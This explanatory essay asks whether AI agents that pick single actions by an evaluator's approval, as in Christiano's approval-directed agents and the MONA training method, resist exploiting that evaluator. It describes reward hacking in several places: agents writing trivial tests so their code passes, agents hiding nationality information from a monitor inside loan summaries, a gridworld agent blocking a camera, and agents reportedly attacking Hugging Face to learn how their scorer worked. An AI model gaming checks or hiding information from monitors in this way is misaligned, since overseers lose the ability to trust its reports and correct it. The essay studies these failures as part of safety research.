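# Does choosing single actions instead of whole plans limit the exploitation of an evaluator?

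## Agents that choose whatever an evaluator rates highest

Many proposed AI systems have an actor that proposes options and an evaluator that scores them, and the system does whatever scores highest. The evaluator may be a person who reads the proposals, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict how people would rate something), or a judge the actor imagines, as when it works out what a careful accountant would think. The design is appealing because people often find it easier to recognise a good option than to specify in advance what makes an option good. But evaluators make mistakes, and an actor that is trying to get high scores benefits as much from an option the evaluator overrates as from one that deserves its high score.

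An actor exploits its evaluator when it gets a high score for an option that the evaluator's designers would not want. An adversarial input is an option whose score is far higher than it deserves because of how the evaluator works. Both fall under what Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), at the AI company DeepMind, call specification gaming, which is behaviour that meets the literal wording of an objective without achieving what its author intended. They give the example of a student who copies homework to get good marks.

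### Actions, plans and outcomes

Suppose an AI assistant is arranging a trip for Nadia, who has a two-day meeting in Lisbon. She could score its work in several ways.

Nadia could score single actions. An action is what the actor does between one evaluation, or one response from its environment, and the next. For example, the assistant proposes the 9:40 flight, Nadia rates it against the other flights, and the assistant turns to hotels only after the airline confirms the booking. This definition doesn't limit the size of an action, so pressing a button and sending a three-page email are both single actions.

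Nadia could instead score a plan, which is a sequence of actions that the actor chooses together. The assistant shows her a complete itinerary with the flight, the hotel, the train to the venue and a message to her host. She gives the whole itinerary one score, and if it scores highest, the assistant carries it all out.

Or she could wait until she is home and score the outcome, meaning what actually happened, including whether she arrived on time, how she slept and what the trip cost. A strike at the airport would lower this score even if the booking was sensible when the assistant made it. Nadia doesn't have to forecast anything to score an outcome, but by then it is too late to stop anything. She can stop an action or a plan if she scores it beforehand, but then she has to rely on her guess about how things will go.

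### Approval-directed agents

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, AI systems that choose actions by their ratings and pursue no outcome of their own. In his example, a machine called Arthur works for a human called Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

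In a later essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano writes the rule as choosing the action *a* that maximises V(*a*), where V(*a*) is how good the human operator would consider *a* upon reflection. He compares this with a goal-directed agent, which acts to maximise a utility function U that might measure how the world turns out.

In chess, a goal-directed player makes the moves that win, while Arthur makes the moves that Hugh would judge to be good. If a brilliant sacrifice would still look like a blunder to Hugh after hours of study, Arthur doesn't play it. Christiano accepts that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the lesser of Arthur's ability and Hugh's.

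The rating is hypothetical, though, so the real Hugh need not rate anything, and the Hugh whose rating Arthur predicts can be much more capable. Arthur predicts what Hugh would say if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide, perhaps with powerful computers and a staff of assistants. Consequences still matter, since Christiano wants Hugh to give higher ratings to actions that Hugh expects to turn out better. They affect Arthur's choice through Hugh's forecast, not through a goal of Arthur's own.

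Even an agent that only seeks approval can take a foolish risk if the ratings record which action was best but not how bad the others were. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh would do better to give a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for excessive caution.

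### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose the assistant has found three hotels in Lisbon. The table lists invented numbers for each hotel's true value (how much Nadia would value it if she knew everything about it) and for the error in the evaluator's score.

| Hotel | True value | Scoring error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfama | 70 | −4 | 66 |
| Baixa | 67 | −3 | 64 |
| Chiado | 64 | +7 | 71 |

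The errors add up to zero, so on average the evaluator neither overrates nor underrates the options. Yet the assistant books the Chiado, the worst of the three, because its score is 7 points too high.

A single made-up table could show an unlucky case, so the next example covers every possible case. Suppose all three hotels are worth 70, and the evaluator is equally likely to rate each one 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The errors can combine in eight equally likely ways. In seven of them, at least one hotel scores 80, so the assistant books a hotel that is overrated by 10 points. In the eighth, all three score 60, so it books one that is underrated by 10 points. The evaluator's average error on any given hotel is zero, but it overrates the hotel that the assistant books by an average of 7.5 points.

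*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that it does not depend on the particular numbers. The chosen option scores at least as high as the truly best option. If the evaluator is right on average, the truly best option's score averages out at its true value, and no option is worth more than that. So the chosen option's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

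The size of the effect depends on how many options compete. When the options are equally good and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, Smith and Winkler found that the winner of three is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the winner of ten by 1.54. With thirty options the figure is about two, according to the textbook by Russell and Norvig that Luke Muehlhauser quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). It shrinks when the options differ more in true value, because a mediocre option then needs a larger error to win. (Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, replaced the simulated figures for this last effect, but its direction stood.)

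Rejecting bad options is also a form of selection. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which concerns language models that modify themselves and keep the changes that test well, includes a case with a single candidate. Suppose a change makes the model one point worse, the test has a typical error of one point, and the model keeps any change that tests above zero. The model usually rejects the change, but when it keeps it, the test has overrated the change by about 1.53 points on average. An evaluator that only accepts or rejects one proposal at a time therefore still tends to overrate the proposals it accepts.

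### Why a search over all plans makes it worse

None of this is very alarming if the errors are noise, since going from three options to thirty less than triples the overrating. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in 2022, at first with Garrett Baker, that the curse becomes extreme when an actor searches through every possible plan for the highest-scoring one.

Turner argues partly from the number of plans. If the trip takes five steps with twenty options at each, Nadia has to rate a hundred actions when the assistant chooses step by step, but 3.2 million plans (20⁵) when it chooses among complete plans. A sixth step raises the number of plans to 64 million. Turner also thinks that some of these plans will exploit the evaluator's weaknesses rather than just benefit from a chance error. In his running example, an AI system is supposed to make diamonds, and its evaluator is a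 group of enhanced humans who spend 5,000 years thinking about how many diamonds a plan would produce. Even these humans have weaknesses, and among all possible long sequences of commands there is probably one that impairs the whole group and leads them to report an enormous number. A search that covers every plan has to show them that one too, and it would score higher than any honest plan for making diamonds. An actor that selects for the highest score is therefore searching for adversarial inputs.

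No real system will check every plan. Turner argues that a capable actor does not have to, because it can find a weakness by reasoning about how the evaluator produces its scores. He also accepts that the problem can be mild. Someone who chooses among three research projects while in a bad mood may pick the wrong one, but this does little harm.

An evaluator with a good record is not necessarily safe. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a predictive model that is accurate, stable and calibrated on its data, then chooses the treatment that the model rates highest. The model predicts a result about as good as the best achievable one, but the real result is zero. Optimising moved the choice to a region where the model had seen little data, so its accuracy elsewhere didn't help. The example is deliberately stylised, but it shows why an evaluator's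 average accuracy on ordinary options can be a poor guide to its accuracy on the option it rates highest.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the optimizer's curse by treating each score as uncertain evidence and combining it with a prior estimate of what such options are worth, which lowers suspiciously high scores. Turner objects that the prior and the estimate of uncertainty can also have flaws, which a wide enough search will find. He is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the actor. These figures are one researcher's guesses. His argument is stronger than the figures because it requires only one bad plan among a great many, but nobody has produced the sequence of commands that would defeat the diamond evaluators.

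Turner illustrates the motive for exploiting an evaluator with two children whose mother wants her son to work hard at school. Evaluation-child wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard, while value-child wants to work hard. At first they behave alike. Then evaluation-child notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that spending time near the gym teacher earns slightly better ratings. If he became clever enough, he might discover that scribbling a certain pattern on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual 8 or 9, and he would have every reason to draw it. Value-child can also make mistakes, but he has no reason to draw the pattern.

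The parable makes a fair point about motives but leaves open how the mother gets value-child. If she has rewarded looking busy, her son may come to value looking busy and pursue it with all his intelligence. Giving an agent its own values replaces the problem of a flawed evaluator with the problem of flawed values, and the parable does not show which problem is smaller.

### Fooling, tampering and training

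Fooling an evaluator's judgement is different from tampering with its machinery. The assistant fools Nadia if it describes a damp basement room so charmingly that she gives it 95. It tampers if it opens the file where her scores are stored and types in 95. Better computer security may prevent tampering, but it doesn't stop the assistant from writing a misleading description. Turner's argument concerns fooling, which is possible even when there is no machinery to tamper with. For example, an agent could choose plans by how highly Albert Einstein would rate them. Einstein is dead and there is no file of his ratings to change, but some plans would still mislead him.

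An agent that aims at high scores is also different from an agent trained using scores. Reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, makes behaviour that earned a high score more likely. The trained system may end up aiming at the score, at what the score was meant to measure, or at something else that happened to go along with both. A value-child could result from training that used his mother's ratings throughout. Turner objects to agents motivated by the evaluation, and says explicitly that he does not object to using scores in training.

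That exemption offers limited reassurance, because training is itself a search for whatever scores well. It can produce behaviour that exploits the evaluator even if the system has never reasoned about evaluators. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR AI, 2023) similarly warns that a model helping to supervise another is more likely to be exploited when it supplies the main system's training signal, and less likely when the training pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. Whether the agent or its training does the selecting, the risk to the evaluator depends on how strongly high scores are selected for.

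An approval-directed agent by definition selects for high scores, but it selects among single actions rather than whole plans. In Nadia's case, it chooses among twenty flights and then twenty hotels, rather than among 3.2 million itineraries. Turner accepts that the danger should be mild when the possible actions are few and simple, but denies this when an action can be several paragraphs of English. Christiano acknowledges in *Abstract approval-direction* that a system trained on human ratings may produce actions so optimised that merely viewing them distorts a person's judgement. Does choosing one action at a time remove most of the danger of choosing whole plans, and does it still do so when the action is text that the evaluator has to read?

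## The case for choosing one action at a time

Christiano has defended choosing single actions in several essays and in replies to critics. He gives four reasons. Some depend on how many actions there are, and others on what an action contains or causes, so any one of them could fail while the others hold.

### Fewer options to search

Nadia's assistant has far fewer flights to choose from than complete itineraries. If adversarial inputs are rare, it will usually miss them when searching flights but probably find some when searching itineraries.

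One reader of Christiano's 2014 essay warned that an agent testing its options on a simulated copy of Hugh would find a sequence of actions that brainwashes Hugh into approving. Someone replied that this happens only if the agent searches over sequences and Hugh rates each sequence as a whole. If it searches over single actions, it can find only single actions that win his approval. The same person granted that a long enough search will still find actions that Hugh misjudges.

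This reason assumes that there are few possible actions. A short list helps when adversarial inputs are rare and nobody knows where they are, but it doesn't make any particular action safer, and it can still contain a terrible one. In one of Christiano's own examples, Arthur has just two options, NULL (do nothing) and HACK (take control of Hugh's judgement). The list also stops being short when an action is a piece of writing, since the number of possible messages grows exponentially with their length, just as the number of plans grows with the number of steps.

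### Actions too small to hold a plan

Another reader compared Arthur to AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximize its total reward. A version of AIXI that maximizes just its next reward would try to seize control of its rewards only if it could succeed in a single step. Christiano replied that designers can make actions too small to contain a whole plan for seizing control. If Nadia's assistant can press only one key at a time, no single action contains all the steps for taking over her email account.

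For this to work, the agent must also have no reason to spread a plan over many small actions. Suppose the assistant can send Nadia an honest summary of her options, which she would rate 70, or a flattering one, which she would rate 60. The flattery would improve her mood, so she would rate tomorrow's proposal 90 instead of 70. An agent that adds up both days' ratings prefers flattery, by 150 to 140. An agent that considers only the rating of its current action sends the honest summary. MONA, a training method that the podcast AXRP (2025) discussed with one of its authors, relies on the same effect.

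Making actions small limits their content, but a small action can still have a large effect. A critic described an action that disables the terminal where Hugh enters his ratings, then takes as long as it needs to gain access to the terminal and enter the highest rating. The agent might only need to press one key to start a program that does this. So the argument also depends on the assumption that no action starts a process that can complete such an exploit before the next evaluation.

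Christiano accepts that the problem comes back if people use the method to evaluate plans. For example, the assistant could propose "adopt this itinerary" as a single action, and Nadia's one rating would cover the whole trip. He thinks the problem is easier in this form, because the overseer can watch the plan unfold and take other precautions. Nadia could read the flight confirmation before the assistant pays for the hotel. This helps if the steps are slow enough for her to follow, she can tell what each one does, and she can undo a bad step or stop the plan before it does harm. It helps less if the first step is a large non-refundable payment, or if the itinerary has already misled her about what to check.

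If a single action is enough for an attack, the result depends on which Hugh rates the actions. In Christiano's comparison, with numbers invented for illustration, the ordinary Hugh would rate NULL (doing nothing) 0.8 and HACK 0.1, while a hacked Hugh would rate NULL 0 and HACK 1. The short-sighted AIXI compares the ratings it would actually receive, 0.8 after doing nothing and 1 after hacking, so it hacks. Arthur instead compares how the same Hugh would rate both actions. If that Hugh is certain to be the ordinary one, Arthur prefers NULL, because it is rated 0.8 and HACK only 0.1.

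Arthur may be unsure which Hugh will do the rating, because that depends on what Arthur itself does. If it gives probability *p* to Hugh being hacked, the expected ratings are:

- NULL: 0.8(1 − *p*)
- HACK: 0.1(1 − *p*) + *p*

HACK wins once *p* is above about 0.41. An agent that expects to hack Hugh could therefore have a reason to do it, and its prediction would come true. To prevent this, Christiano defines approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened, which sets *p* to zero in this example.

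Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects Christiano's proposed methods for building approval-directed agents but thinks the idea of asking the unmanipulated evaluator may be worth keeping. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he compares it to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest, but is put off by imagining how appalled Hugh would be by the trick. Byrnes doesn't know whether this can lead to a safe AI system. Even if it can, the imagined Hugh is judging a whole plan, so the protection does not come from choosing single actions.

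### What the evaluator has to know

Christiano also argues that it is easier to judge an action than a distant outcome. In *Approval directed agents*, he says that an overseer who judges outcomes directly would have to be extremely intelligent and able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. He writes in *Abstract approval-direction* that, to judge an AI system's action well enough to guide the system, he needs to know everything it knows "and nothing more".

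He illustrates this with an AI system that has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People could work out which one with enough reflection. But to give the system a reason to choose well, the evaluator only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given what the system knows and how long the system has to think.

Suppose the system's evidence makes it 70 per cent likely that the diamond is in box A. An evaluator with the same evidence rates choosing A higher than choosing any other box, so the system chooses A. It finds the diamond seven times out of ten, which is the best it can do with that evidence.

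Now suppose the evaluator has looked inside both boxes and will rate the right choice 1 and the wrong choice 0. The system doesn't know what the evaluator saw, so it expects a rating of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, and the evaluator's extra knowledge doesn't change its choice of A.

It does matter if the evaluator knows less than the system. Suppose the system notices a scratch on box B that makes it 90 per cent likely that the diamond is there. The evaluator misses the scratch and still favours A. An approval-directed system that predicts this rating chooses A, even though it thinks A is probably empty. It also has no reason to point out the scratch, unless the evaluator would rate that highly.

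The example therefore assumes that the evaluator can understand an action and the evidence behind it. That depends on what the action involves, so making actions shorter or fewer does not guarantee it. Byrnes imagines an AI system that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he made up. He argues that a supervisor who doesn't know what it means cannot evaluate the suggestion. He adds that the system might need billions or trillions of evaluations, far too many for people to do, so a learned substitute would have to do them. The substitute's judgement could then differ from the person's.

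Christiano's answer is to give the evaluator more help. In an essay published on Arbital, he says that users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems. They can be slower, taking a few days to evaluate a decision that the system makes in a few seconds, and they can use other AI systems to help them. *Approval directed agents* proposes starting with simple agents and simple overseers and improving both together.

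Christiano also suggests evaluating decisions in finer detail. Hugh could rate how a chess program explores possible continuations instead of rating the move it finally chooses. If he were able to think carefully about each of billions of small decisions, the resulting system could be much smarter than he is. But he would also have to tell whether each small decision is sensible, which may be difficult if its value depends on thousands of others. *Abstract approval-direction* leaves open whether people working with AI assistants for a limited time, such as a week, would learn enough to evaluate an AI system's decisions.

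Some outcomes are easy to judge. Opening a box is easier than weighing the evidence about what is inside, and Nadia can tell whether she slept well without analysing hotel reviews. Christiano's argument applies best to outcomes that are distant or that people don't yet know how to value. Even then, an evaluator who wants useful actions has to give foresight approval, a score based on how useful it predicts an action will be later. The two-box example shows that the evaluator doesn't have to see further ahead than the agent, but seeing as far as the agent is still hard if the agent can see a long way ahead.

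### Milder mistakes

Christiano expects mistakes in an approval-directed agent to do less damage than mistakes in a goal-directed one. In *Approval directed agents*, he imagines that Hugh, who evaluates the actions of an agent called Arthur, is apathetic and evaluates them only superficially. Arthur then behaves half-heartedly rather than aggressively pursuing a distorted version of Hugh's values, and Hugh soon notices, unless he deliberately approved of actions that hide the problem. A system with the wrong goal would have a reason to hide the mistake, since its users might otherwise correct it. If Arthur is smarter than Hugh expects, Christiano thinks the only problem is that some of its intelligence is wasted.

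In his Arbital essay, he compares the range of acceptable behaviour to a massive crater around the ideal. An AI system with only a vague understanding of people can still predict that they would disapprove of it killing them. If its understanding is roughly right, it will ask its users what to do and avoid manipulating them, and they can then correct its other mistakes.

Christiano reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment. A system that predicts human approval might learn the general rule that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but be mistaken about what utility is. It might then kill its users because that would maximise utility as it understands it. Christiano is unconvinced, because the prediction that people would approve of this looks comically bad to a human. He accepts that the mistake might be less obvious to a machine,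 but still thinks it is easy to predict that people won't generally endorse actions that lead to their deaths.

Ryan Carey, commenting on the same essay, raised a different problem. He agreed that actions near the good ones may also be good if the system samples from the sorts of things people do. But if it optimises, it may find an extreme action that scores well for a reason nobody anticipated. The region of good actions could be very large and still not contain the action with the highest predicted approval.

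Christiano had suggested a possible answer in 2014: make the agent's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would then perform a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it, and Hugh presumably wouldn't approve of a search for mistakes in his own ratings. One reader objected that this just moves the mistakes down a level, since Hugh can also misjudge a step in Arthur's reasoning. The objection seems right, but the change could still help if Hugh can recognise a search for his mistakes more easily than an action that exploits one.

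The severity of the mistakes also depends on what a careless evaluator happens to reward. If Nadia gives 80 to any proposal with a neat layout, she will get neat, mediocre proposals. If she gives 95 to any booking that promises a full refund, an assistant that selects for high ratings will promise refunds whether or not the hotel offers them. She never deliberately approved of hiding anything, but she may not discover the lie until she tries to cancel. The argument therefore relies on the evaluator noticing a bad action in time to correct it. Choosing one action at a time gives her more chances to do so, unless the first bad action takes those chances away.

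Christiano allows for another exception. If Hugh accidentally specifies the wrong overseer, and that overseer is rational, it will approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh so that he doesn't fix the mistake. Arthur would then have a reason to deceive Hugh. Christiano thinks this is unlikely, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh probably won't specify some other intelligent overseer.

### Supervising process instead of outcomes

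Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun (2022) of Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, later made a similar case for checking work step by step. They distinguish supervising a process, by checking whether each step makes sense, from supervising outcomes, by training a whole system on its results. They credit most of the ideas to Christiano and Jonathan Uesato.

Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of a person who wants to know whether iron supplements would help. The person clarifies the question, searches for studies, checks whether each one is relevant and well designed, discards the weak ones and summarises the rest. A supervisor can check each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work. Stuhlmüller and Byun compare this to the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

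The same distinction applies to a system that gives business advice. Its developers could train it on business returns, so that it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, with help from AI tools, judges in advance to be good.

Stuhlmüller and Byun see two advantages in supervising the process. It can work for tasks such as forecasting decades ahead, where outcome data would be expensive or impossible to collect. It also gives the system no outcome measure to game. They expect that a capable system trained on outcomes would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that were the easiest way to get a good evaluation.

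But someone still has to evaluate the steps, and that evaluator can make mistakes too. Stuhlmüller and Byun list "persuading people in short conversations" among the short tasks on which it is easier to exceed human ability, so a short step could be persuasive enough to mislead the person who checks it. Their proposal has one protection that approval-directed agents lack, because it can train systems to imitate how people carry out each step. Imitation creates less pressure to find the highest-scoring step, so Carey's objection applies less strongly. However, Stuhlmüller and Byun also allow training on human feedback, which can bring that pressure back.

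The approach also requires that a long task can be broken into short steps that make sense on their own. Even then, developers may be tempted to train the whole system on its results. Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that this can almost always improve performance on any one measure, though the steps may then stop making sense individually. They hope that process-based systems would reject such changes, but one reader of the Ought essay doubted that maintainers under strong pressure to improve results would build a system to do so. Another reader thought that people might do better to spend their limited supervision time specifying the desired outcome more carefully.

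## Training on single steps: the MONA method and its experiments

A supervisor can approve every step of a task and still miss an exploit that spans several steps. Training that adds up the scores for a whole task can make such an exploit worthwhile, as flattery was for the assistant that counted both days of Nadia's ratings.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method that removes this payoff. In the method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, training optimizes only the current step, while the evaluator looks further ahead. The researchers, all from Google DeepMind, presented it at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. In an accompanying blog post, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah say that the method draws on Christiano's approval-directed agents. The paper makes the most developed case for single actions, with a formula,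 a theorem and experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues call exploitation "reward hacking" and distinguish two kinds. In single-step exploitation, one undesired action gets a high reward. In multi-step exploitation, an undesired strategy gets a high total reward, and at least two of its steps are necessary for that total but not sufficient alone. Nadia's assistant would be using a single-step exploit if it described a bad hotel so well that she gave it 95. It would be using a multi-step exploit if it first persuaded her to let it fill in her rating forms and later entered 100 on each.

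METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a real case of multi-step behaviour directed at an evaluator. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, apparently to understand how their scorer worked.

### The two training objectives

Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy, written π, which is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. At step *t*, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy that maximises

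E[ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + γ *r*(*s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ₊₁) + γ² *r*(*s*ₜ₊₂, *a*ₜ₊₂) + … ]

and the dots stand for the same kind of term at every later step until the task ends. The symbols mean the following:

- *s*ₜ is the state at step *t*, such as the bookings and emails that exist so far.
- *a*ₜ is the action that the policy chooses in that state, so *a*ₜ = π(*s*ₜ).
- *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the reward for taking that action in that state.
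- γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. At 1 they count in full, and at 0 they don't count at all.
- E is the expected value, an average over the ways things might go after the action.

MONA looks for the policy that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + *r*ᴬ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

Here *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward, and *r*ᴬ is foresight approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The formula has no terms for later steps. When the assistant books a flight, the immediate reward might be zero because Nadia hasn't travelled yet. The approval reflects how useful the booking looks for getting her to Lisbon. A developer doesn't have to separate the two parts, and in the experiments with language models a single score covers both.

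Approval can come from people's ratings, a model of those ratings, a panel of forecasters or even a research project. It must not depend on what actually happened after the action.

An agent trained with MONA can still follow a long plan, provided that each step earns approval when the agent takes it. It can also do better than the evaluator would. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, an agent that optimises perfectly will earn at least as much expected reward as the expert. This is an advantage over imitation, which can at best match the expert.

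They also prove that if approval measures how well the highest-reward policy would do, MONA finds that policy. If the reward has a flaw, that policy may exploit it, and approval of this kind would teach the agent to do the same. MONA's protection therefore depends on an evaluator whose forecasts don't include the reward from an exploit.

### What the agent still has a reason to control

In Theorem 3.1, Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to describe which parts of its situation the agent has an incentive to control. The agent has an incentive to control anything on a path of arrows from its action to a reward that training counts towards that action.

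In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state and, through it, every later state. Each state affects a reward that the agent is trained to maximize, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, the agent is trained to maximize only the immediate reward and the current approval. It therefore has an incentive to control these and the current state, but not any later state or reward.

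Approval comes from an evaluator, so the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever is evaluating it now. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, giving the example of an agent that makes a human rater believe an action will turn out well. Nadia's assistant would still have a reason to mislead her about the hotel she is rating today.

The proof is short because the diagram already includes the main assumption, that approval does not depend on later states. If approval did depend on them, a path would run from the action through those states to the approval, and the agent would again have a reason to control them.

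The theorem also concerns the incentives that training creates, which may not determine everything the agent does. An exploit could consist of steps that each happen to look best to the evaluator. An agent that has acquired goals of its own could also choose an action now that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA doesn't reward such behaviour, but it doesn't rule it out. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent is much less likely to find a long exploit by accident than by optimising for it, but they don't prove this.

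### Writing tests and then passing them

The paper reports three main experiments, each comparing MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both agents receive the same rewards at each step and differ only in whether later rewards influence the training of earlier actions. An evaluator therefore scores each of the ordinary agents' steps too. If these agents still learn multi-step exploits, scoring each step is not enough to prevent them when training adds up the scores.

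In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash received a short programming problem. It wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with its expected output, and then wrote the program. Another copy of Gemini scored the tests for validity and correctness, but its instructions did not mention whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's main score was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length. The experiment represents a future in which people rely partly on an AI system to measure its own work.

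Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They admit this may have subtly affected its learning. They ran the experiment ten times with each method, each time with a different random seed (a number that fixes the random choices in a run).

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing trivial tests. For a problem about sorting numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and then wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. It scored well on its own tests and badly on better tests the researchers had kept back. The MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on the researchers' tests. They had also tried the exploit during training, but did not learn to use it.

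Some invented numbers show why. In this experiment, the score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's program would pass 60 per cent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones.

| Tests | Weighted test score | Program score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

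Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because it compares the totals. MONA compares only the first scores when it trains the agent to write tests, so it favours the thorough ones.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked David Lindner, a co-author of the paper, why thorough tests would score higher at all. A trivial test can be correct, so an evaluator who looks only at correctness should rate it as highly as a thorough one. Lindner thought the main reason was that the model scoring the tests had a slight bias toward fuller ones, although it wasn't instructed to reward them. The team did not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

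MONA removed the reason to write bad tests, and the evaluator's mild preference probably gave the agent a reason to write good ones. This preference is only 0.01 in the table. Without it, the result would depend on what the agent tended to write before training, and if it were reversed, MONA would train the agent to write trivial tests. Lindner considers such a preference realistic because a person who couldn't judge the tests properly would still find ten copies of the same test odd. That seems fair for this exploit, but a subtler exploit might start with a step that looks normal.

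### Passing hidden information between steps

In the second experiment, Gemini read an invented application for a $5,000 loan and wrote a summary of it. It then accepted or rejected the application, seeing only the summary. The researchers wanted a decision that didn't use the applicant's nationality, so another model monitored the summary and penalized any reference to nationality, even an indirect one.

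The researchers generated the applications so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow, meaning whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. An agent that relied on cash flow could therefore expect 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 per application, the best possible score without using nationality.

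The researchers ran each method with five seeds. The ordinary agents scored well above 0.4, although the monitor gave them almost no penalties. To find out how, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents then did much worse, which shows that hidden information about nationality was passing from the first step to the second. The MONA agents scored close to the 0.4 limit, and changing the nationality made little difference to their scores.

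The experiment shows that an agent can learn to get information past a monitor, but it is weak evidence that the monitor's penalty taught the ordinary agents to hide what they were doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid the information. They suspect that Gemini tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before this training.

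Farquhar and colleagues also checked whether the exploit needed two steps. They gave the ordinary agent's summaries to a separate copy of Gemini that had no training on the task. Early on, the agent did little better than this copy, so the summaries alone could influence such a reader. Later the agent did better because it had learned to write and read the summaries in a coordinated way. They call the early version of the exploit single-step and the later one multi-step.

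MONA avoided both versions, because a misleading summary earned reward only one step later, when the loan decision came. Whether MONA prevents an exploit therefore depends on when the reward arrives, as well as on how many actions the exploit needs. If the monitor itself had given higher scores to misleading summaries, MONA would have reinforced them.

### Blocking a camera

The third experiment takes place on a small grid, where an agent can push two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for every step. The researchers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then put both boxes in the hole.

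In this setting, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize, from one, as in MONA, to the maximum of 50. With a horizon of one step, the agent did not learn the exploit. Longer horizons made the exploit more common but also tended to improve the agent's performance on the task. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, but at some horizons it still did so without using the exploit.

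The MONA paper also made the exploit harder by requiring more boxes to block the camera, and found that longer horizons were then safe. This finding is of limited use to a designer, who won't know how complicated the exploits in a real task are.

The researchers used a version with neural networks to test whether MONA can stop an agent from using an exploit it already knows, as well as keep it from discovering one. They started with an agent that always blocked the camera. After MONA training, it stopped blocking the camera and pushed a single box into the hole.

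However, the approval in these experiments came from a policy that the researchers had computed using the correct goal, so the evaluator's judgments were in effect correct, apart from any noise the researchers added. The grid experiments clearly demonstrate the mechanism, but they provide little evidence about how MONA works when the evaluator has to judge unfamiliar actions.

The researchers also built an auction game, in which they expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two agents to collude over several auctions. The agents tried various ways of colluding but never settled on one, so the game could not test MONA. The researchers attribute this to the training setup. The three main experiments use settings designed to make exploitation appear and easy to see, so they don't show how often ordinary training would produce it in other settings.

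### When approval depends on outcomes

Training on one step at a time is not enough to limit exploitation of the evaluator if the score for that step already includes what happens later. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by changing how approval was calculated in the loan experiment. After the agent wrote its summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval score for the summary.

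Exploitation returned even though training still considered only one step. The agent soon learned to pass hidden information about nationality to the copy, and changing the nationality again affected the decisions. An incentive to influence the copy had replaced the agent's incentive to cooperate with its own later self. This is why Farquhar and colleagues insist that approval should reflect how good an action looks in advance. That rules out hindsight feedback, where the evaluator sees the outcome before scoring.

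Between pure foresight and full knowledge of the outcome there are several intermediate kinds of approval. Farquhar and colleagues list six, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| What the evaluator does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the evaluator finished the task | The agent can't learn plans that the evaluator couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent finishes the task | The evaluator can misjudge the action |
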